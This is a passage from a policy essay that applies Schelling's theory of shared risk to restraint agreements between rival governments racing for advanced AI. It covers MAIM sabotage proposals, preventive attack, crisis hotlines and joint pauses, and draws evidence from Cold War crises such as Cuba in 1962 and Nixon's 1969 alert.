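A simplified calculation, which is not Schelling's own, shows how much each government's fear of the other can raise the risk. Suppose each has a 5 per cent chance of speeding up because of the alarm alone, and that its chance rises by 0.8 of a point for every percentage point by which it raises its estimate of the other's. Once each takes the other's 5 per cent into account, both are at 9 per cent. Repeating the adjustment brings them to about 12, then 15, and eventually 25 per cent, five times the starting figure. If each reacted by only half a point for every point, they would settle at 10 per cent. If each reacted by a full point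 or more, both chances would keep rising until both governments were certain to speed up.

A standoff over AI is less urgent than the burglar's case because a bullet settles matters at once, whereas a week's head start in AI may settle nothing. A government can therefore usually wait for better evidence. Waiting would look riskier if both sides expected AI systems to take over AI research soon, because even a short lead might then grow quickly.

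Speeding up also makes the race more dangerous. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage warns that fierce rivalry already leads companies to skimp on safety and security. If laboratories skipped tests during a standoff, X, the expected loss from a race, would rise. A rise from 4 to 6 would lower the cheater's limit from 20 to 14 per cent. This should make the cheater give way sooner, but only if its leaders noticed the added danger. Because tests are skipped inside laboratories, leaders could easily go on relying on an old estimate.

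Sarah Kreps, a political scientist writing in the same collection, thinks the long uncertain period before very advanced AI arrives is more dangerous than its arrival. She suggests that a faster race could be more stable if it were transparent, because rivals would better understand each other's positions. A restraint agreement would prolong that uncertain period, but it could also bring inspectors, who would reduce the uncertainty. If restraint broke down, laboratories would probably be more secretive than she hopes.

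### Attacking before it is too late

A government that is falling behind may launch a preventive attack while it still can, to stop its rival from becoming too strong later. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives two precedents for the idea. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. No attack followed in either case, so these are better evidence that governments think about preventive war than that they start it.

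The political scientist James Fearon, also in the RAND collection, doubts that advanced AI could disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker could never rehearse such a strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, keep its systems off networks and move its weapons around. If he is right, a government that has fallen behind has less reason to attack. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe the technology can do. A government that feared a rival was about to gain the ability to disarm it could attack even if such a strike was impossible.

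The side that is ahead could try to reduce this fear by promising not to exploit its lead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States might make such a promise believable. By "restraint" they mean not using powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, rather than limiting AI development. They see two difficulties. First, the promise would have to hold after AI had made the United States far stronger, when it might gain a lot and lose little by breaking it. Second, intentions change, since new leaders take office and old ones may become more ambitious once domination is within reach. Public promises work partly because voters punish leaders who break them, but Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would do so for the sake of a foreign adversary.

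Still, they argue that the promise may not need to be fully believable. For illustration, suppose a government counts foreign domination as a loss of 10 and puts its chance at 30 per cent, so waiting carries an expected loss of 3. Attacking carries a certain loss of 1 plus a 5 per cent chance of a war it counts as a loss of 30, for an expected loss of 2.5, so the government attacks. If reassurance lowered the estimated chance of domination to 20 per cent, the expected loss from waiting would fall to 2 and the government would hold off. The promise may also need to last only until the weaker side catches up.

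A believable promise would also affect the threat to race. It would make losing a race less frightening, but it would also reduce what the winner gains and so give each government less reason to cheat. If both governments made such promises and kept them, the second effect could be larger. But a government that has just broken one agreement would have trouble getting the other to believe a new promise.

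### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

MAIM, proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*, is the best-known scheme for AI that relies on escalation. It would deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, which could range from covert interference to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think something like this already exists, because AI projects are easy to disrupt and no great power would accept a rival gaining such an advantage. They want to make it more stable through clearly communicated steps of escalation, data centres far from cities, and more openness about what the data centres are doing.

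MAIM's threat of sabotage is easier to believe than a threat to resume racing, because successful sabotage benefits the threatener by removing the danger. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, as opposed to deterrence by punishment. But Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND pointed out a weakness in denial. A state loses about as much by giving up an AI project as by having a rival destroy it, so the state might as well try.

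Simple algebra shows when this objection matters. Suppose a state gains 1 if its project succeeds, and sabotage stops the project with probability m. If failure only means missing that gain, the expected payoff from trying is 1 − m, which is never negative. If failure also brings an extra loss of c, trying stops being worthwhile when c is more than (1 − m)/m. When sabotage works nine times in ten, an extra loss of about 0.11 is enough, and the money wasted on the project might amount to that much. When sabotage works half the time, the extra loss has to be larger than the gain from success.

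MIRI doubts that sabotage would work often enough. Developers watch training runs closely and can return to a saved copy if something goes wrong, so interference may only delay them. MIRI's essay also describes exercises in which players acting for the American and Chinese governments sabotaged each other's AI projects, which often slowed both sides without stopping them. The essay concludes that MAIM would need to threaten broader attacks, on targets unrelated to AI. It also argues that the proposal is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals open their data centres to inspection, but without inspection nobody knows when to carry out the threat.

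Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied to the critics in September 2025.

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| A determined state would go ahead anyway | The threat would still make it spend money on protection and avoid the riskiest methods, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions |
| Poor intelligence would lead to mistaken attacks | That danger comes from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM |
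| There is no clear line that triggers sabotage | One line is fully automated AI research, and deterrence can work without exact lines, as it does against cyberattacks on power grids |
| Automated research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks | Most projections say months to years, and inspections would make earlier lines possible |
| The threat is coercive | Seeking total dominance is the coercive act, and sabotage is self-defence |

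Their second reply is strongest if the alternative is an unrestrained race. It is weaker under an agreement that already limits chips and training runs, because the parties could choose to keep sabotage out of it, and adding sabotage would create a new way for a false alarm to cause a war. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that a wary government won't accept limits unless it can stop a rival that breaks them, and they do say that deterrence would lead states to accept inspections. This answer has some merit, but it requires the threats to come before the trust.

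In Powell's terms, vague limits give a government a reason to probe, because it doesn't know where its rival's limit lies. Defenders of this vagueness expect early, mild sabotage to show a government that it has gone too far, which could work if both sides understand the signal. It also means that the two learn each other's limits by attacking each other.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate, Oscar Delaney gives rough odds that deterrence would work if the United States were ahead and China were trying to stop it. He puts the chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless at 70 per cent, the chance that it would then take action serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months at 60 per cent, and the chance that the United States would then back down at 60 per cent. Multiplied together, these give about a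 25 per cent chance of success. The estimates are one researcher's judgement, but a one-in-four chance of success, as estimated by a sympathetic reviewer, is a weak basis for an agreement.

Delaney also notes that stronger computer security at the laboratories could make escalation worse, since a rival that can no longer interfere quietly may turn to physical attacks. Yet weak security leaves models open to theft. The side with fewer options for sabotage has more reason to raise the stakes. Powell suggests in a footnote that a state expecting to win at one level of conflict would want to keep the conflict from spreading. By the same reasoning, a state expecting to lose at that level might want to make the conflict more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer open war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or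 stealing their models.

### Ways out, and what they cost

In a Cold War essay (reprinted as Schelling 2005), Schelling also called for military collaboration with potential enemies to make war less likely or less violent. For a standoff over AI, the obvious tools are an emergency line, a joint pause in training, and rules agreed in advance for returning to the limits. Each would make the standoff less likely to run out of control, or less harmful if it did, so each can also weaken the threat.

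An emergency line, like the one the American and Chinese governments have announced, lets an accused government explain a strange reading before its rival's laboratories react. But a government that had cheated could also use the line to apologise and make offers. In the earlier example, an alarm had to lead to a slide about 43 per cent of the time to deter a government with X at 4. If calls on the line halved a 45 per cent chance of a slide for guilty and innocent alike, the threat would no longer deter that government. Restricting the line to technical staff, who could exchange evidence but not bargain, would weaken the threat less, but the line would then be less useful in a crisis that needed a bargain.

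During a joint pause, both governments would stop all large training runs while inspectors worked. If inspectors could confirm that every site had stopped, a pause would let a guilty government give way without admitting anything. In the example where confessing cost the cheater 0.5, the cheater's limit was 30 per cent and the threatener yielded first. If a pause removed that cost, the cheater's limit would fall to 20 per cent and the cheater would yield first. An innocent government could also join the pause, so it too would have something to concede.

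The same pause makes cheating more attractive beforehand. If backing down carries no penalty, the cheater that plans to hold on until the risk passes 5 per cent expects to gain if the chance that the threatener is timid is above 21 per cent. With a penalty of 0.5 for backing down, that chance must be above 47 per cent. Public humiliation for backing down therefore deters a breach, but prolongs the standoff if one happens. If inspectors couldn't check every site, a pause would be even worse, because the honest side would stop and the cheater would carry on.

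The two sides could declare in advance how they would return to the limits after a slide, for instance by shutting down chips in equal steps under inspection. Schelling's two nervous countries on alert needed something like this. Such a plan would make a race shorter and less harmful, and so less frightening. If it halved both X and Y, from 4 and 2.5 to 2 and 1.25, the cheater's limit would rise from 20 to 33 per cent and the threatener's from 29 to 44. Each government could hold on longer, so slides would probably happen more often, but each would do half the damage. If the cheater held on to its limit with or without the plan, the threatener's expected loss from racing would fall slightly, from 0.50 to 0.42. A government mainly worried about surviving its own threat might find this worthwhile, even though it leaves more room for cheating.

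The parties could make the terms for backing down worse over time. A government that shut down a forbidden run within, say, two weeks of an alarm might face only a private finding, but after that the inspectors would publish what they knew. This would encourage governments to stop early, when the accumulated risk is smallest. It would also let cheaters continue for two weeks after an alarm without public exposure, unless each government could use this option only once.

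## What Cold War crises show about threats of shared risk

In models of a standoff, leaders notice a shared danger and give way when it grows too large. Real leaders may not notice the danger, or may accept more of it than leaders do in the models. The best evidence comes from the Cold War, when events sometimes moved faster than leaders could control.

### The Cuban missile crisis

The worst day of the Cuban missile crisis was 27 October 1962, three days after Kennedy's blockade took effect. An American U-2 spy plane got lost near the North Pole and strayed into Soviet airspace. The American fighters sent to meet it carried nuclear-armed missiles because of the alert. Over Cuba, Soviet officers shot down another U-2 without permission from Moscow, killing its pilot. American radars hastily set up to watch the south were prone to false warnings of incoming missiles. Pauly and McDermott use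 these events to show how a crisis can seem to slip out of its leaders' control.

Khrushchev announced the next day that he would remove the missiles. In his letter to Kennedy, he pointed out that Soviet forces could easily have taken the stray plane for a nuclear bomber. The accident was evidently on his mind, though mentioning it was also a good way to embarrass Kennedy.

The accidents of 27 October may have hurried Khrushchev, but he was already willing to withdraw the missiles if the Americans promised not to invade Cuba. He had told his colleagues so on 25 October and made the offer the next day. On the 27th he publicly demanded that the Americans also remove their missiles from Turkey, then settled for a private promise that they would.

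Khrushchev also had reason to fear a deliberate attack. The United States had far stronger forces around Cuba and was preparing to invade, and Kennedy's brother Robert warned the Soviet ambassador that time was short. A leader who feared a planned invasion would have behaved much like one who feared an accident.

The danger affected Kennedy too. He and his advisers had agreed to bomb an anti-aircraft site if it shot down an American plane, but he held back when this happened. He also agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. This is awkward for anyone who wants to enforce an agreement through shared risk, because the Soviet Union won a concession after secretly installing missiles in Cuba.

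On the same day, American warships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. This was one of the greatest dangers of the crisis, but it probably had no influence on Kennedy.

An essay in Military Strategy Magazine argues that even with records as plentiful as those on the Cuban missile crisis, nobody can isolate a leader's reasons without distorting them. Still, the timing of events supports the conclusion that fear of losing control probably hurried a settlement Khrushchev was already seeking. A slide into AI racing could also make leaders feel that subordinates were acting without them, but they would rarely face a situation where waiting until morning might be too late.

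### Nixon's secret alert of 1969

Seven years later President Richard Nixon tried to create this kind of fear on purpose, to make North Vietnam negotiate an end to the Vietnam War on his terms. He told his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, that if the North Vietnamese believed he was obsessed with communism and that nobody could restrain him when he was angry, they would soon beg for peace. He called this the "Madman theory".

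In October 1969 Nixon ordered a nuclear alert meant to be noticed by Soviet intelligence but not by the American public. Eighteen B-52 bombers carrying thermonuclear weapons flew towards Soviet airspace, turned at the last minute and circled nearby. Nixon had also told Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, to shake his head in a meeting with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and say that the president was out of control.

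The flights stopped after three days with no visible result. Moscow did not bring North Vietnam to a settlement, and the war went on for years. Pauly and McDermott quote the North Vietnamese diplomat Nguyen Co Thach, who said long afterward that Hanoi had seen through the act. Nixon was bringing American troops home step by step, so his "big stick" was getting smaller. Dobrynin concluded that Nixon was not a strong leader.

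Historians with access to the archives disagree about what the alert was for. Another explanation is that Nixon wanted to discourage a Soviet nuclear attack on China, which had clashed with the Soviet Union on their border that year. Given this disagreement, Soviet leaders are unlikely to have found the message clear.

Nixon ran a real risk, though his opponents hardly believed in it. At one base, untrained crews loaded the bombers, and two B-52s flew so close to each other that an Air Force report later called the operation unsafe. Pauly and McDermott add that because Nixon drank heavily, he probably had less control of himself than either he or the North Vietnamese thought.

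The act might have failed even if Hanoi had believed it, because a government that thinks its enemy is mad has little reason to expect that giving in will make it safe. Pauly and McDermott cite research that gives this explanation for why unpredictable dictators' threats fail.

A government that secretly sped up work at its AI laboratories to frighten a rival could be misread in the same way, although it would have months to explain itself if the race were slow.

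### What the statistics show

Most statistical work on nuclear crises asks whether the side with more weapons gets its way. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, found that it is more likely to. Like Schelling, he treats crises as contests in risk-taking. In his account, a state with more nuclear weapons than its opponent can tolerate a higher risk of war because it expects to suffer less in one. In a standoff over AI, the side that would lose less from a race would have this advantage. Kroenig's study and a chapter titled *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes* each cover 52 pairs of opposing states. The chapter reports that superior states were more than ten times as likely as inferior ones to achieve their basic goals.

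Different data gave a different answer. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, examined more than 200 military threats, made between 1918 and 2001, that were meant to compel another state to do something. Nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than others. The Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of their work, gives the figures:

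| Who made the threat | How often it succeeded |
|---|---|
| States with nuclear weapons | 20% |
| States without nuclear weapons | 32% |
| Nuclear states threatening a state that had none | 16% |

Nuclear states succeeded ten times, which implies about 50 attempts. Six more successes would have raised their success rate to that of the other states, so the table is weak evidence that nuclear weapons make threats less effective, and better evidence that they don't make threats much more effective.

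Each side criticized the other's data. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, pointed out that Kroenig's 52 observations came from only 20 crises. For example, he had counted the Cuban crisis once as an American victory and again as a Soviet defeat. They compared this double counting to an exit poll that lists every voter twice.

Sechser and Fuhrmann also objected to Kroenig's treatment of the Berlin crisis of 1961, which the Soviet Union won against the United States and its allies. The Americans had more nuclear weapons, so the case should count against Kroenig's theory that nuclear superiority helps states win crises. But he also paired the Soviet Union separately with Britain and France, which had smaller arsenals than the Soviets, and this produced four observations in the theory's favour. When Sechser and Fuhrmann allowed for the American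 promise to defend its allies, the advantage of superiority disappeared.

Kroenig (2013) objected that some of Sechser and Fuhrmann's results suggest that militarily weaker states make more successful threats, which he took as a sign of faulty data. Sechser and Fuhrmann answered that strong states do not always get their way, because weak states often have good reasons to resist stronger ones, such as their reputation and domestic politics.

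Later work has mostly challenged Kroenig's finding. Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, called it "extremely unrobust" because it did not hold under other reasonable ways of classifying cases and building the model. Kyungwon Suh's *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* found that having the larger arsenal does not make a nuclear opponent less likely to start a crisis. The Carnegie Endowment's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn't Superior* (2023) raises the possibility that superiority is a disadvantage.

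All of these studies have a selection problem, because states choose which crises to enter. Suppose a strong state demands 90 per cent of a disputed territory and a weak one demands 30 per cent of another, and each succeeds half the time. Their success rates would be equal, though the strong state would gain three times as large a share on average. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, Downes and Glaser argue that both camps have neglected this problem. If states can stay out of a crisis, those that enter tend to be well matched, and what they do during the crisis decides the outcome. A large nuclear advantage should help only when a threat takes the target by surprise. Their earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30 per cent.

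Even labelling the cases is difficult. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of Sechser and Fuhrmann's work, reports the political scientist Kyle Beardsley's worry that some results may depend on which state is labelled the "challenger". His example is Cuba, where the Soviet Union installed the missiles but the United States demanded their removal.

None of these studies measures how far a crisis was out of its leaders' control. They compare arsenals with outcomes, so they provide little evidence about whether the risk of losing control influenced those outcomes. Sechser and Fuhrmann say that in both sides' data, behaviour during a crisis predicts the outcome better than conventional military strength does. A show of force might work by raising the shared risk, but it might also work by showing that a government is ready to fight.

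Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald argue in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) that the conflicting results are unsurprising because nuclear crises do not all work the same way. They sort crises by whether either side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first and by how well leaders can control escalation. Schelling's threats fit crises where neither side gains from striking first but escalation is hard to control. If Bell and Macdonald are right, an average over 20 crises mixes a few where chance mattered with others where it did not.

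The statistics give some reason to doubt that an AI lead alone would win a standoff, but they cover threats of sudden attack, not threats to start a race that governments could call off halfway.

### Small forces as tripwires

Schelling treated American troops in Europe as trip wires that might draw the United States into a war. In *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argue that small tripwire forces usually do not deter attacks, because the deaths of a few soldiers may not bring their country into a war. Even if they do, a small force cannot stop an attacker, which may expect to seize what it wants before help arrives.

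Two Cold War cases illustrate the weak link between losing troops and going to war. The United States withdrew its combat troops from South Korea in 1949 but still went to war when North Korea invaded the next year. In October 1983 a truck bomb in Beirut killed 241 American servicemen, and within months the United States had pulled its marines out of Lebanon. In survey experiments on Americans, Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward found the link weaker than the tripwire argument requires.

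Stationing nuclear weapons on an ally's territory may add little deterrence. It raises the risk of an accident or an unauthorised launch, so in theory it should make an attacker more careful. But a 2014 study by Fuhrmann and Sechser found that, while an alliance with a nuclear state helped to deter attacks, stationing the weapons on the ally's soil made no detectable difference.

These results do not refute Schelling, because the troops in Europe he wrote about numbered in the hundreds of thousands and could fight. A large force both raises the risk of a wider war and makes conquest harder, so when it deters an attack, we cannot tell which effect mattered. The evidence counts more against the idea that a cheap device can deter solely through what it might set off.

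A cheater on an AI agreement would have reason to ignore a tripwire if it expected to finish its model before a rival's laboratories could restart, just as an invader would if it expected to seize territory quickly. However, the cheater's rival might still catch up later.

### Angry and frightened leaders

Pauly and McDermott argue that the uncertainty comes from leaders' own choices. They replace Schelling's slippery slope with a cliff that has ledges. A climber who falls will probably land on a ledge, where she can climb back up or go further down, and the other side fears that she will choose badly.

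Psychologists have found that people in charge tend to overestimate their control over events, so a leader may discount the chance of an accident and hold out for too long. They have also found that leaders tend to see an opponent as more united than it is, while assuming that the opponent understands the divisions on their own side. During the Cold War, many American officials treated the Soviet Union as a single actor but expected Soviet leaders to know that Congress could overturn a president's promise. After an AI breach, a government could make the same mistake and conclude that a rival government had planned it, when the rival's laboratory had acted on its own.

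Angry people take more risks and expect to win, while frightened people see more danger and become cautious. A threat that leaves something to chance is supposed to frighten the cheater, but discovering the cheating may well anger the government that kept its word. That anger would make its threat to race more believable and the race harder to stop. A government that feels falsely accused might also become angry.

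Governments have cited anger in their threats. During the Middle East war of 1973, the Americans warned Moscow not to send troops. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, replied that Soviet leaders had become so angry that they wanted to send them. In 1991 the American secretary of state, James Baker, told Iraq's foreign minister that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, the American people would demand vengeance. Pauly and McDermott offer these remarks as evidence that policymakers expect anger to matter, though neither remark proves that the threat worked.

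They also describe an older case in which the person making the threat really had lost control of others. In 1757 the French general Montcalm besieged Fort William Henry, a British post in North America with a garrison of 2,300. He warned the defenders that once his cannon fired, he might not be able to restrain the indigenous warriors fighting beside him. The defenders held out for another week, then surrendered in return for safe passage. The warriors, who had travelled hundreds of miles for plunder, did not accept terms that denied it to them, and some attacked the British as they left. Montcalm's warning was true, but it did not bring a quick surrender, and he could not keep his promise of safe passage.

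Most of this psychological evidence comes from laboratory studies of ordinary people and from historical examples that Pauly and McDermott selected, so it shows what leaders may do but not how often. McDermott (2026) adds that hypersonic missiles and AI in weapons could make misperception worse, partly by giving leaders less time.

Like Montcalm's allies, AI companies could have their own reasons to carry on after a settlement, but a government would usually have time to cut off their electricity.

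### Whether leaders manipulate risk at all

The main objection to Schelling's theory is that leaders hardly ever do what it describes. They try to keep control and back away when they begin to lose it. Sechser and Fuhrmann have called the deliberate use of shared risk a "brinkmanship myth". *Standoffs*, a chapter of their work on nuclear coercion, notes that governments have rarely made explicit nuclear threats to compel others. It also cites the political scientist Robert Art, who observed that such threats tend to be vague enough to allow a retreat.

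The Cuban crisis largely fits the objection. As the danger grew, Khrushchev forbade his commanders to use nuclear weapons without orders from Moscow, and Kennedy put off retaliating for the lost plane. Nixon's alert came closer to deliberate manipulation of risk, but no one has identified anything it achieved.

Kennedy's planning during the Berlin crisis of 1961 is some evidence on the other side. He wrote to NATO's commander that the Soviets had to see that the alliance was ready to fight at a lower level, and so realise how great the risk of nuclear war was. The options included a few nuclear strikes to demonstrate will, and Kennedy acknowledged that the allies would only partly control what followed. The plan matches Schelling's idea almost exactly, but it was never used because no war broke out.

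Pauly and McDermott reply that scholars are wrong to look for leaders deliberately raising the risk, because leaders can fear a loss of control that nobody intended. Schelling's own first example was a war that neither side planned. Powell's models also predict that leaders will be cautious. On this view, Kennedy and Khrushchev were careful because they feared losing control of the crisis.

Both sides of this argument can be right, because leaders may seldom create a risk on purpose and still be influenced by one that arises anyway. The claim that risk influences them is harder to test, since a fear that stopped a government from starting a crisis would leave no crisis to study. Henry Kissinger made a similar point about deterrence in general, that nobody can demonstrate why something did not happen.

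Cold War crises are better evidence that unplanned background fear restrains states than that a clause in a restraint agreement could do so by creating such fear deliberately. A slow AI race would probably inspire less of that fear than nuclear weapons did.
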